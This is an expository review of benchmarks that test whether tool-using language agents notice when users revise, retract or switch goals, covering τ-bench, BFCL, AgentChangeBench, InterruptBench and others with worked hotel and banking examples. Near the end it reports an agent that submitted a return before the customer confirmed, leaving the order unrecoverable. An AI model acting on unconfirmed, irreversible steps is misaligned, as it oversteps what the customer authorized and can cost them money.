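# Testing whether tool-using language agents keep up when users change their goals

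## How a changed request becomes a wrong tool call

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person by operating other software. The model operates this software through tools, which are functions that search a database, book a room or send a message. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the function's name and a value for each of its inputs, called arguments. The surrounding program, not the model, then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) treats "tool use" and "function calling" as two names for the same ability.

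Users sometimes change a request halfway through a conversation. If the agent misses the change, there is often no visible error. The call still has the right form and the tool still runs, but a user who has moved her trip to another weekend gets a list of hotels for the original one. Since October 2025, researchers have published several tests for this failure, with quite different definitions of a change and criteria for deciding that an agent has missed one.

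### The conversation as the record of the goal

Tao, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents*, write down the standard set-up. At turn $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, which is either a message from the user or the result of a tool, and produces an output $a_t$, which is either a reply or a tool call. Besides the list of tools, all it has to go on is the history so far:

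$$H_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the plain version of this set-up, the history only grows, so when the user replaces a date, the old one stays in the text. It often appears several times, in the opening message, the agent's first call, the results of that call, and the agent's summary of those results. No field stores the date the user now wants. Each time the model acts, it has to work out the current goal (the task and requirements in effect after all changes so far) from the transcript. A stale argument is a value that was right earlier in the conversation but that the user has since replaced or withdrawn.

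### One hotel search, three changes

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon for herself and her husband, two nights from 12 June, at no more than €150 a night. The agent has a tool that takes a city, two dates, a number of guests and a price limit, so it writes:

`search_hotels(city="Lisbon", check_in="12 June", check_out="14 June", guests=2, max_price=150)`

The user then changes her request three times. She first says that they will arrive on the 19th instead. Later she mentions that her sister is coming too. Finally, she decides that she would pay up to €200, but she will mention this only if the agent asks. The table gives the correct call after each change and a call that misses it, with stale values in bold.

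| After the change | Call | check_in | check_out | guests | max_price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrival date | correct | 19 June | 21 June | 2 | 150 |
| | stale | **12 June** | **14 June** | 2 | 150 |
| Sister joins | correct | 19 June | 21 June | 3 | 150 |
| | stale | 19 June | 21 June | **2** | 150 |
| Budget raised in private | correct, once the agent has asked | 19 June | 21 June | 3 | 200 |
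| | stale | 19 June | 21 June | 3 | **150** |

The new check-in date is an explicit change because the user states it, but she never mentions the check-out date. That date must also change because she asked for two nights. An agent that updates only the check-in date will search with a check-out date earlier than the check-in date.

The mention of the sister is an implicit change, because the user never asks for a third place but what she says implies one. The test writer has to make a judgement here that the explicit change did not require. The sister might live in Lisbon, so a careful agent might ask whether she needs a bed. Marking the two-guest call wrong assumes that any sensible listener would have counted three guests, or at least checked.

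The budget change is awkward to judge because the user never announced it. The €150 call is stale by definition, yet everything in the conversation supports it. The agent is at fault only if it had a reason to ask about the budget and didn't, for example after a search for three people at €150 returned nothing. Rechecking every requirement before every call would catch all such changes, but few users would tolerate it for long.

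All three are revisions, because the user replaces one requirement with another and the task stays the same. If she had removed the price limit, that would be a retraction. If she had moved on from the hotel to a restaurant for the same evening, that would be a task switch. The city, date and number of people would carry over, but the price limit probably wouldn't. Retractions and task switches can also be explicit, implicit or unannounced.

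A correct call after a change depends on several abilities, and a test may probe any of them. The agent has to notice the change and work out what else it affects, such as the check-out date. It has to keep the requirements that still hold, such as the €150 limit, which still applies after the sister joins even if it seems likely that three people will pay more than two. It also has to use the updated details in the call, because a model can reply "the 19th, noted" and then send the tool the 12th. A single wrong call rarely shows which of these steps failed. The agent that searched for 12 June could have overlooked the new date, or acknowledged it and then copied its own earlier call.

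### Slot tables, and why tool use outgrew them

Researchers on dialogue systems worked on a version of this problem long before language models could call tools. They treated a conversation about a hotel or a train as a form with a fixed list of slots, such as area, price range and number of people. The system had to give the value of every slot after each user message, a task called dialogue state tracking. Annotators labeled each turn of a recorded conversation with the correct values, and a common score, joint goal accuracy, counted a turn as correct only if every slot matched. Under this kind of scoring, a stale value counts as an error at the turn where the system fails to replace it.

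Someone had to define the slot tables in advance. Tao and colleagues argue that such tables do not suit tool-using agents, which face open-ended entities, constraints that shift as results come in, and several goals that depend on one another. For example, a predefined table has no slot for "the hotel nearest my sister's conference, unless it has no lift." A system can also fill every slot correctly and still send the wrong tool call. A recorded conversation also can't react to the system, so if the system asks a question that the original speaker never heard, it gets no answer.

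Tao and colleagues have since brought back a looser kind of table. At every turn, their agent writes down the user's goals, the constraints and the details still missing, then reads this summary at the next turn. On τ-bench, the customer-service test described below, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 77.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 63.5% to 66.5% on airline tasks, though most of the failures remained.

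### Grading the outcome: τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) replaced the recorded conversation with a live one and the table of slots with a database. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, following instructions that set out the customer's identity, goals and preferences. The agent cannot see these instructions. It has a policy document, tools that read from or write to the database, and whatever the customer tells it.

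In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. When the conversation ends, the grading procedure compares the final database with the one correct outcome, in which the only change is the return of the water bottle from a specific order, refunded to a specific credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

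This works only if each set of instructions permits exactly one outcome. Yao and colleagues put much of their effort into ensuring this, running every retail task more than 40 times with one model and rewriting instructions that turned out to be ambiguous. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Because the simulated customer words things differently each time, they also measured consistency. Their metric, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ separate attempts at a task. They estimate it from $c$ successes in $n$ trials as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, averaged over tasks. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of retail tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 on those tasks was below 25%. The GPT-5.5 agent that averaged 77.5% with no added record succeeded on all four attempts in only 46.0% of the tasks.

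After a user changes their goal, a stale argument in a call that writes to the database, such as a booking for 12 June, fails the task unless the agent fully undoes its effect before the conversation ends. A search doesn't change the database, so an agent can look up the wrong weekend, correct itself and still pass. The grade also doesn't show why an agent failed. Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 failed retail conversations and attributed 55% of the failures to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer, but in their example of a wrong argument, the agent picked the wrong lamp from a complicated inventory, and the customer hadn't changed her mind. The simulated user also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that plays the customer moved the same agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

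### Grading the calls: BFCL

The Berkeley leaderboard began by grading the call itself. Patil and colleagues explain in a summary for lay readers that, for single requests, the grader inspects the structure of the call without running the tool, which lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. A sample item in the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5. The answer key names the function and lists the accepted values of each argument: 10 for the base, 5 for the height, and either "units" or an empty entry for the unit. This kind of check would catch a date left over from before the user changed a request, but a test with only one request has no earlier date for the agent to reuse.

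BFCL's multi-turn part has 800 scripted dialogues, built from 200 conversations in four variants, in simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) describes the scoring. Every turn has reference calls. If the reference includes a tool call and the model makes none, the dialogue fails at that turn. Otherwise the grader checks that the simulated service is in the state the reference calls produce, and that the model has obtained every result those calls return. A dialogue passes only if every turn passes.

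As *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) notes, these rules do not penalize extra calls that do no harm. An agent that searches for the wrong weekend and then the right one in the same turn would therefore pass, much as it would in τ-bench. An agent that books the wrong weekend and corrects the booking a turn later would fail, though it could still pass in τ-bench if the correction left the database exactly matching the reference.

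The larger difference is that BFCL's user follows a script and never answers the agent's questions, while τ-bench's simulated customer can reply. In one of BFCL's four variants, the user withholds a required value for a turn. The agent should ask for it, but the script supplies it on the next turn either way. Asking earns no credit, and a guess affects the score only through the state it leaves behind. On an ordinary turn, where the reference calls a tool, an agent that stops to ask fails the dialogue. BFCL as it stands therefore can't test an unannounced change such as the private €200 budget.

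### The cost of spreading a request over several messages

Any test of changed goals needs a conversation of several turns, and length alone makes models perform worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The first piece gives the general request, and each later one adds a detail. In the hotel example, the opening message would ask for a room in Lisbon, and the dates, guests and price limit would follow one at a time. A simulated user released at most one piece per turn and never took anything back. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

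Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions were split across several messages than when one message gave them in full. To check that splitting the instructions had not lost information, they also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their single-message score.

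One of the six tasks uses function calls from BFCL, and scores on it fell especially steeply for some models. GPT-4.1 dropped from 94.7% to 62.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8% to 36.3%, although both scored above 98% on the bulleted list. The models mostly became less consistent. Across all tasks, their scores in the best tenth of runs dropped by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace this to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong attempts. They also found that models give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the middle ones, so they could miss a change of goal made mid-conversation. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at each turn raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks only from 59.1% to 65.3%, against a baseline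 of 93.0%.

These models are now old. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee that gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, discussed the models' age and judged that the conclusions still held. Later measurements mostly support those conclusions. In a retest by Laban's team, described in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss was 33%, down from 39%. Laban expected steeper drops when users change their minds, but the retest did not measure this.

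Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models and found a gap for each, from 0.137 on a scale of 0 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Function calls were again among the most affected tasks. They then replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Function-calling scores rose for all five models, by 0.223 on average. On programming tasks the same change lowered scores by 0.133, presumably because the earlier drafts of the code were useful. Li and colleagues never changed the user's goal, so their result is only suggestive here, but it fits the idea that an agent's own earlier calls can lead it to keep using an old value.

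All this makes a raw drop in score hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 90% of hotel searches right when one message contains everything, and 60% when the user changes the date partway through. If the agent scores 70% on a turn-matched control, a conversation of the same length in which the goal stays the same, then the longer conversation accounts for 20 of the 30 points lost and the change for the other 10. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) treat revealing a detail, revising one and switching tasks as separate steps, and vary the number of each independently.

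For a fair comparison, the control has to spread the requirements over as many messages as the test conversation does, with the user giving 19 June as her arrival date from the start. If the control's extra turns are small talk, the whole request can still be in one message, and the model avoids most of the difficulty that Laban and colleagues measured.

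## Announced goal changes in customer service: AgentChangeBench

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), the first of the new tests, came out in October 2025 and gives the customer several goals in a row. It contains 315 customer-service tasks, of which 50 concern a bank, 100 an airline and 165 a shop. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, supplied the software that runs the tasks and the templates for 50 of the airline tasks and 114 of the retail tasks. People and language models wrote the rest.

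As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, but here each customer has an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, transactions and dispute, that the agent can't see. The customer moves to the next goal once the agent has done something helpful, when the agent asks if there is anything else, or after four messages on the same goal. A list of three goals therefore produces two changes, and some tasks have only one goal and so no change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), which compares such tests, classes these changes as openly announced and triggered by the outcome of the previous goal. That is mostly right, although the four-message rule also lets a customer move on with the earlier goal unfinished.

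The five personas are a polite customer who likes to go step by step, an easily distracted one, a hurried business customer, a curious one who asks for explanations, and a suspicious one who wants proof that everything is secure. Rana and colleagues also give the benchmark's size as 2,835 task sequences. According to the *AgentChangeBench* README, which introduces the project's code, this number comes from repeated trials and personas. It probably counts conversations rather than distinct tasks, since 315 tasks times three runs times three models is exactly 2,835.

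### From authentication to dispute

In an invented example, a banking customer has the goals authentication, transactions and dispute. Each customer message and each agent reply counts as one turn. The customer gives her phone number at turn 1 and asks for June's transactions at turn 3. At turn 5 she says she doesn't recognize a $90 payment and wants to dispute it. She tells the agent to go ahead at turn 7 and, after an error, to try again at turn 9. The agent makes one tool call in each of its turns.

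| Turn | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `get_customer_by_phone(phone)` | customer found, with account A7 |
| 4 | `get_transactions(A7, 1 June, 30 June)` | a list including T1 ($20) and T2 ($90) |
| 6 | `get_transactions(A7, 1 June, 30 June)` | the same list |
| 8 | `file_dispute(A7, T2, "unauthorized")` | error |
| 10 | `file_dispute(A7, T2, "unauthorized")` | dispute filed |

To file the dispute, the agent has to keep the customer's verified identity and the account number, as well as the payment number, which appeared only in a tool's output. It has to stop listing transactions and drop the June date range. Dropping the dates takes no effort because the dispute tool has no date argument. Everything the customer said earlier is still true.

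### The four measures

Task success rate (TSR) is a weighted average of three scores:

$$\text{TSR} = 0.25\,C + 0.45\,A + 0.30\,N$$

Here $C$ is the share of required facts that the agent tells the customer, $A$ is the share of required actions it carries out, and $N$ is the share of written statements about its conduct that are true, for example that it verified the customer's identity before unlocking a card. Rana and colleagues also describe $C$ rather differently, as a language model's rating of how relevant, clear and helpful the conversation was. Suppose the agent above gave one of two required facts, completed all three actions and satisfied three of four statements. Its TSR is $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.75 = 0.80$. TSR gives partial credit, unlike τ-bench's all-or-nothing grade, so an average TSR of 80% doesn't mean that the agent completed 80% of its tasks.

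Tool use efficiency (TUE) combines the share of calls that run without an error, $T$, with the share whose arguments fit the tool's schema, $P$:

$$\text{TUE} = 0.6\,T + 0.4\,P$$

A call passes the schema check if it includes every required argument and each argument has the right type and lies in the permitted range. All five calls in the example pass and four of them run, so TUE is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.88$.

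Tool call redundancy rate (TCRR) is the number of redundant calls divided by the number of all calls:

$$\text{TCRR} = \frac{\text{redundant calls}}{\text{all calls}}$$

A call is redundant if it exactly repeats another within three turns, or if it exceeds the limit of two calls to the same function in one batch. In the example, the calls at turns 6 and 10 both repeat earlier ones, so the redundancy rate is $2/5 = 40\%$. The repeated lookup was unnecessary. The second attempt at the dispute was a sensible response to an error, but it still counts as redundant because the definition has no exception for retries.

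Goal-shift recovery time (GSRT) consists of three delays. If the customer introduces a new goal at turn $\tau$, then

$$\text{GSRT} = (t_{\text{ack}} - \tau,\; t_{\text{tool}} - \tau,\; t_{\text{outcome}} - \tau)$$

where the three times are the turns at which the agent first acknowledges the new goal, first calls a relevant tool and achieves the goal. An event that never happens counts as infinitely late. For the change at turn 3, all three events happen at turn 4, so the delays are $(1, 1, 1)$. For the dispute, which the customer raises at turn 5, suppose the agent acknowledges it at turn 6. The first relevant call comes at turn 8 and the outcome at turn 10, giving $(1, 3, 5)$. After the conversation, a language model reads the transcript, with the list of goals to hand, and picks out these turns.

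Rana and colleagues also report a recovery rate, the share of goal changes that the agent acknowledges without transferring the customer to a human. The example scores 100%, and would have even if the agent had failed to file the dispute.

### Results

Rana and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell below gives task success, recovery rate and redundancy rate, in percent. "Reused" tasks come from τ²-bench templates, with goal lists added.

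| Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.3 / 79.3 / 61.5 | 57.5 / 58.5 / 71.8 | 27.9 / 57.7 / 58.7 |
| Airline, reused | 64.8 / 91.6 / 36.6 | 60.4 / 90.7 / 36.7 | 54.0 / 32.1 / 14.5 |
| Airline, new | 59.5 / 92.2 / 13.5 | 69.9 / 79.2 / 24.1 | 40.7 / – / 17.6 |
| Retail, reused | 62.3 / 91.9 / 70.2 | 79.6 / 89.5 / 65.4 | 64.8 / 67.8 / 68.7 |
| Retail, new | 50.7 / 88.0 / 89.1 | 61.6 / 91.8 / 75.9 | 51.3 / 53.5 / 66.5 |

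These figures come from the detailed results in the appendix, and the main text sometimes differs from them. The main text gives Gemini's task success in banking as 47.4% and presents Claude's results on reused retail tasks as results on new ones. The abstract highlights the contrast between GPT-4o's 92.2% recovery on airline tasks and Gemini's 48.6%. But Rana and colleagues explain in the appendix that they ran out of credits to assess Gemini's recovery on the new airline tasks, and the README lists the same 48.6% under banking, so it is best to ignore that number.

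Claude had the highest task success on four of the five sets. The partial credit in TSR matters on the new airline and retail tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini often scored zero there on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of consistent success, but their TSR was roughly 40% to 60%. Average task success also varied with the customer's manner, from 43% for the suspicious persona to 58% for the curious one.

The redundancy results are the most striking. On the new retail tasks, GPT-4o made 663 calls. All had arguments that fitted the schema and 98% ran without an error, yet 591 were redundant, mostly because they looked up the same information again. GPT-4o scored only 11.4% for telling the customer the required facts, which Rana and colleagues attribute to repeated requests for confirmation. The small open model Qwen2.5-14B, which they ran only once, had nearly the same task success on these tasks (48.2%) with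 a redundancy rate of 36.9%. So an agent can make valid calls and still make little use of what it has already found out. This is wasteful, but it is a different fault from acting on an old goal.

The recovery rates are easy to misread because almost every change that the three main models did not recover from involved a transfer to a human. Their recovery and transfer rates add up to more than 96% in every set with data. In banking, for example, Claude recovered from 58.5% of changes and transferred the customer in 40.1%. Agents that kept the customer rarely failed to acknowledge the new goal. A transfer may also be the right decision. In a sample conversation, GPT-4o handed the customer over after a dispute had failed and the customer had asked about wire-transfer limits, which none of its tools could look up.

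These rates are also hard to compare across models because they cover different sets of goal changes. On the same new retail tasks, the evaluation recorded 50 goal changes for GPT-4o, 71 for Gemini and 134 for Claude. The simulated customer doesn't always get through the whole list of goals, and the judge may miss a change.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired since February 2026. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of its airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. Sierra has also fixed many of the original tasks, so some templates that AgentChangeBench reuses may have contained errors.

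### A queue of tasks

AgentChangeBench mostly tests whether an agent can handle a series of tasks. The changes are explicit task switches, and the next goal usually doesn't change the facts of the previous one. The customer who disputes a payment still has the same account, and she hasn't withdrawn her request to see the June transactions. A series of goals like hers need not produce any outdated tool arguments.

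An agent could still make such an error by looking up the same order again after a customer returns an item from it and then asks where another order is. Most of the measures would not reveal the mistake. The old order number fits the schema, the call runs, and the agent has acknowledged the new request, so neither TUE nor the recovery rate would change. The same would be true in the banking example if the agent disputed the $20 payment instead of the $90 one. The outcome delay would record a failure if the judge noticed, and the action score would fall if the grader compared the payment numbers.

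It isn't clear that the grader does this. In the one task that Rana and colleagues print in full, the customer wants to unlock a card and then dispute a charge. The action score covers verifying the customer's identity and unlocking the card. It includes a score for "parameter accuracy" but lists no expected values, and elsewhere Rana and colleagues use that phrase to mean that arguments fit the schema. The required actions leave out the dispute, the goal the customer changes to, which appears only in a statement that the agent guided the customer through filing it. In the sample conversation for this task, the customer asks for both things in the first message, so the agent has the second goal before it starts on the first.

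The redundancy rate comes closest to detecting a stale argument. If the user in the hotel example moves her arrival to 19 June and the agent searches for 12 June again, the second search counts as redundant because it exactly duplicates the first. But a harmless second look at an order counts the same way. If the agent updates the check-in date but leaves the old check-out date, the call doesn't duplicate any earlier one, so it isn't counted.

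The benchmark also lacks a turn-matched control. Rana and colleagues describe a comparison of task success with and without goal changes, but give no figures. Comparing reused tasks with new ones can't replace this control, since both kinds contain goal changes and the tasks differ. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are scripted and often explicitly signaled, and plan to add ambiguous changes, partial reversals and overlapping goals.

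### More recent comparisons

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) has a similar structure. In each of its 2,620 problems, a simulated user opens with a vague request, answers the agent's questions and then makes two follow-up requests. In one problem, the user asks when "a big game" is and specifies a Lakers match in October only after the agent asks. A language model judges the agent's handling of each of the three requests separately.

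All nine models tested on ToolTurns scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 74.7% of opening requests, 65.4% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second ones, and it completed all three in 39.8% of dialogues. However, ToolTurns doesn't test how agents handle a changed request, because Gholami and colleagues instruct the simulated user to ask for something further while generally keeping the same core goal and entities.

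The drop also does not show how much harder it is to rely on earlier conversation, because the judge is given only the tool results from the current request. In one dialogue, the model Gemma 4 repeated a wallet balance that a tool had returned during the previous request, and the judge marked the figures as fabricated. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much of the drop comes from the judge lacking earlier tool results.

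*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison for newer models facing real contradictions. It tests agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, using 181 tasks in which the user adds or replaces requirements after the agent reaches a set stage, such as seeing the first search results. For example, a user who wanted a daytime flight may then ask for an overnight one. Agents fully completed between 28.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 43.1% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5%. Some of the failures happened before the user contradicted an earlier request, because a requirement counts as unmet even if the agent never gets far enough to receive it.

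Replacing a requirement was not consistently harder than adding one. On tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks, all five models met a smaller share of requirements when the user replaced a requirement outright than when the user added one. Opus 5.5 fell from 85.8% with additions to 69.7% with replacements. On the longer research tasks of Mind2Web 2, all five did better with replacements, and Opus 5.5 rose from 48.0% to 56.8%. The tasks with additions were not matched to those with replacements, so differences between the tasks may well explain both results.

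## Changes that arrive while the agent is already acting: InterruptBench

AgentChangeBench's customers usually wait for a natural break before raising the next goal, whereas InterruptBench interrupts the agent while it is working. Zou, Miao and colleagues introduced InterruptBench in *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026). They built it from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-verified tasks on five websites: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. *IHBench* (2026) later took a similar approach with voice agents, interrupting them partway through a workflow stage so that they have to work out where they stopped.

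### Keep, redo or undo

Suppose the hotel user moves her arrival to 19 June after the agent has started. If the agent has only searched for the 12th, it can search again and ignore the old results. If it has typed the 12th into a booking form, that date stays there until the agent replaces it, even if the agent understood the message. If it has already booked, it has to cancel, which may cost money or be impossible. Some of its work, such as a list of hotels near her sister's conference, is still useful, so the agent has to decide what to keep, redo and undo.

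Mistakes in state-changing calls are much more damaging than mistakes in lookups. *SABER* (2025) reports that, in a regression on three models' τ-bench runs, each additional deviation in state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55–92% on airline tasks and 87–96% on retail tasks. Part of the gap between the two kinds of mistake comes from τ-bench's grading, which ignores wasted lookups.

### Working backwards from the final task

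Zou and colleagues keep each WebArena-Lite task as the final goal and alter the opening request, so that the user has something to change later. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the altered requests and the interrupting messages. Each task has three versions:

- **Addition:** the opening request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- **Revision:** the opening request contains a wrong detail, and the message corrects it.
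- **Retraction:** the opening request contains an extra constraint, and the message withdraws it.

The request and the message together must mean the same as the original task, so Zou and colleagues can reuse the original grading. The message must also sound natural. Leaving it out must change the correct answer, which they checked by hand for each message. Because all three versions end in the same task, their scores are easier to compare than DynaRev's.

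To time the message for each agent, the test software first lets the agent work through the opening request without interruption and counts its actions. The software then replays those actions up to a set point, 60% of the way through by default, inserts the message and lets the agent continue with the website as the replayed actions left it. If the first run took 15 actions, the message arrives after the ninth.

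### One map task, interrupted three ways

Zou and colleagues work through only one example, an addition. The user asks how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare, without giving a starting point. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the origin and clicks "Go". The user then says that the trip starts from Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the successful run, the agent replaces the origin, recalculates the routes and reports the new difference in travel times. In the failed run, the old origin stays in the "From" field, and the agent reports a difference based on the wrong route.

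The agent had already guessed the missing detail, so it has to replace that guess even though the user hasn't contradicted herself. An addition can therefore cause much the same error as a revision.

In an invented revision of the same task, the user first asks for the times from the Andy Warhol Museum. The agent has looked up the walking time and is about to look up the driving time when she says she meant Randyland. The agent now has to change the origin and repeat the walking search. If it only looks up the driving time from Randyland, it will subtract times for two different trips, even though the form shows the right origin.

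In a retraction, she might first ask for the difference over a round trip and then say that one way is enough. An agent that has already looked up both outbound times can keep them and drop the return journey. It has nothing to undo on the website, but it could still wrongly report the round-trip difference. IntentFlux, a later test, examines retraction with withdrawn decoys.

### Results

Zou and colleagues tested six models from 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the message about the change, followed after the slash by the percentage solved without it. The grader checks the final goal in both cases, so the second figure shows how often an agent succeeds without learning of the change. The last column covers a separate set of requests with three changes of mixed kinds.

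| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.2 / 13.3 | 53.9 / 2.4 | 51.5 / 30.3 | 41.8 / 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2 / 13.3 | 41.2 / 4.2 | 38.8 / 26.1 | 41.2 / 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2 / 8.5 | 37.0 / 4.8 | 37.6 / 17.6 | 38.8 / 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7 / 11.5 | 26.1 / 1.8 | 29.7 / 16.4 | 20.6 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.7 / 8.5 | 26.1 / 0.6 | 28.5 / 20.0 | 23.6 / 4.2 |
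| Mistral Large 3 | 21.8 / 8.5 | 17.6 / 2.4 | 19.4 / 12.7 | 13.9 / 3.0 |

The single-change figures are sums of the paper's counts of tasks solved with the message, without it, or both ways. Two captions in the appendix swap the labels of these groups, but the labels in the main text agree with the reported success curves.

The revision results are the clearest evidence that agents use the message, since they almost never succeed without it. The retraction results are less clear, because Opus solved 50 of the 165 tasks without being told that a constraint had been withdrawn. If every withdrawn constraint changed the answer, it should have failed without that information. Some constraints probably made no difference to the answer, or the agent ignored them, or the grader accepted a looser answer. The retraction scores therefore overstate how often agents adapted.

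The kind of change shifted any one model's final score by at most about five percentage points, but the website mattered far more. In a separate comparison of interruption times, Opus solved 71.4% of tasks on the shop's management system and 30.8% on the map at the default interruption point. This suggests that much of the score reflects how well the agent can use each site even without interruptions.

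Zou and colleagues never gave the agents the complete request at the start, so we can't tell how much interruptions lower the success rate. Opus might solve 55% of these tasks without interruption, which would mean it adapts almost perfectly, or it might solve 80%, which would mean it adapts much less well. To support their conclusion that handling interruptions is a persistent bottleneck, they need a baseline in which the agents get the whole request in one message.

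With three changes, scores mostly rose after each message. Opus went from 5.5% with no messages to 21.2%, 36.4% and 41.8%. This is expected because the agent doesn't have the whole goal until the third message. It is more useful to compare the final scores with those from runs with only one change. Opus, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral all did worse with three changes, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well. Zou and colleagues also interpret DeepSeek's decline from 21.2% to 20.6% between the second and third messages as a sign that later updates interfere with earlier ones, but that decline amounts to one task.

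### Speed and timing

To measure how quickly agents adapt, Zou and colleagues count the actions $\tau_i$ that an agent takes between the message and success on task $i$. The success rate within $k$ actions, over $N$ tasks, is

$$SR(k) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : \tau_i \le k \,\}\right|}{N}$$

where the numerator is the number of tasks that the agent solves within $k$ actions of the message. Success rates rose quickly up to about ten actions and then leveled off. With additions, Opus had solved about 50% of the tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty. Failures took longer. With revisions, Sonnet averaged about 8 actions on tasks that it solved only because of the message, and 21 on tasks that it failed both with and without it.

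Additions hardly changed the average number of actions, but they made some models write more. Haiku's output grew by 44%, from 3,896 to 5,595 tokens (the units of text a model produces), while Opus's grew by 8%. The runs used for comparison had only the incomplete opening request, so some of the extra text may come from the added detail in the task.

Zou and colleagues also tried inserting the message 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the first run. They conclude that large models do better with late interruptions and smaller ones with early interruptions, but their data support this only weakly. Opus improved from 47.3% at the earliest point to 57.0% at the latest, while Sonnet fell from 47.3% to 42.4% and DeepSeek from 30.3% to 24.2%. With 165 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about four points, so the smaller differences could be noise.

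Haiku seems to fall furthest, from 43.6% to 24.2%, but its results at the last three points are identical to DeepSeek's on every website. Mistral's results at the latest point are also identical to Qwen's. These look like copying errors and make much of the evidence about smaller models unreliable.

### An exchange that blocks a return

On the map, the agent can always type in a new origin, but a customer-service agent may be unable to undo an action. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes a τ²-bench retail task in which a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a larger one and a desk lamp for a dimmer one. An agent called Simia submitted an exchange, and the customer then asked for a return. τ²-bench's retail policy allows a return only while the order's status is "delivered", and the exchange had changed it to "exchange requested",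 so the return was no longer possible.

When Hu and colleagues' own agent did the same task, the customer changed the request before the agent had submitted anything, and the return went through. Hu and colleagues caution that the two conversations developed independently, so they are examples of a behavior rather than a comparison of the agents in the same situation. Simia may have acted too soon, or its customer may have asked for the change later.

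The agent's behavior can determine when it learns of a change. In one *τ-bench* script, quoted in *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025), the customer is to mention a preference for another payment card if the agent asks for confirmation. An agent that doesn't ask may charge the wrong card before it learns of the preference.

Hu and colleagues give a clearer example of acting too soon. A customer asked to return an office chair, and an agent called LoopTool submitted the return without waiting for confirmation. When the customer then wanted an exchange instead, LoopTool's attempt failed because the order no longer counted as delivered. It then tried and failed to cancel the order, tried to cancel the return with a tool that didn't exist, and finally transferred the customer to a human. LoopTool had clearly identified the new goal, but it had made its mistake before the customer changed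 the request.

Whether a call is irreversible depends on the shop's rules. The retail policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lets a customer return one item from an order after requesting an exchange of another. Under that policy, exchanging the lamp alone would not have blocked a return of the bottle.

This matters for test design because a change can make the final goal unreachable for some agents and not others. *Trajectory2Task* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks for the same retail simulation by first running a sequence of tool calls and then writing a request that leads to their result, such as a return that turns into an exchange. Every final goal is therefore reachable from the starting database, but it may no longer be reachable after a hasty agent has changed the database.

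### Poor tracking or poor recovery?

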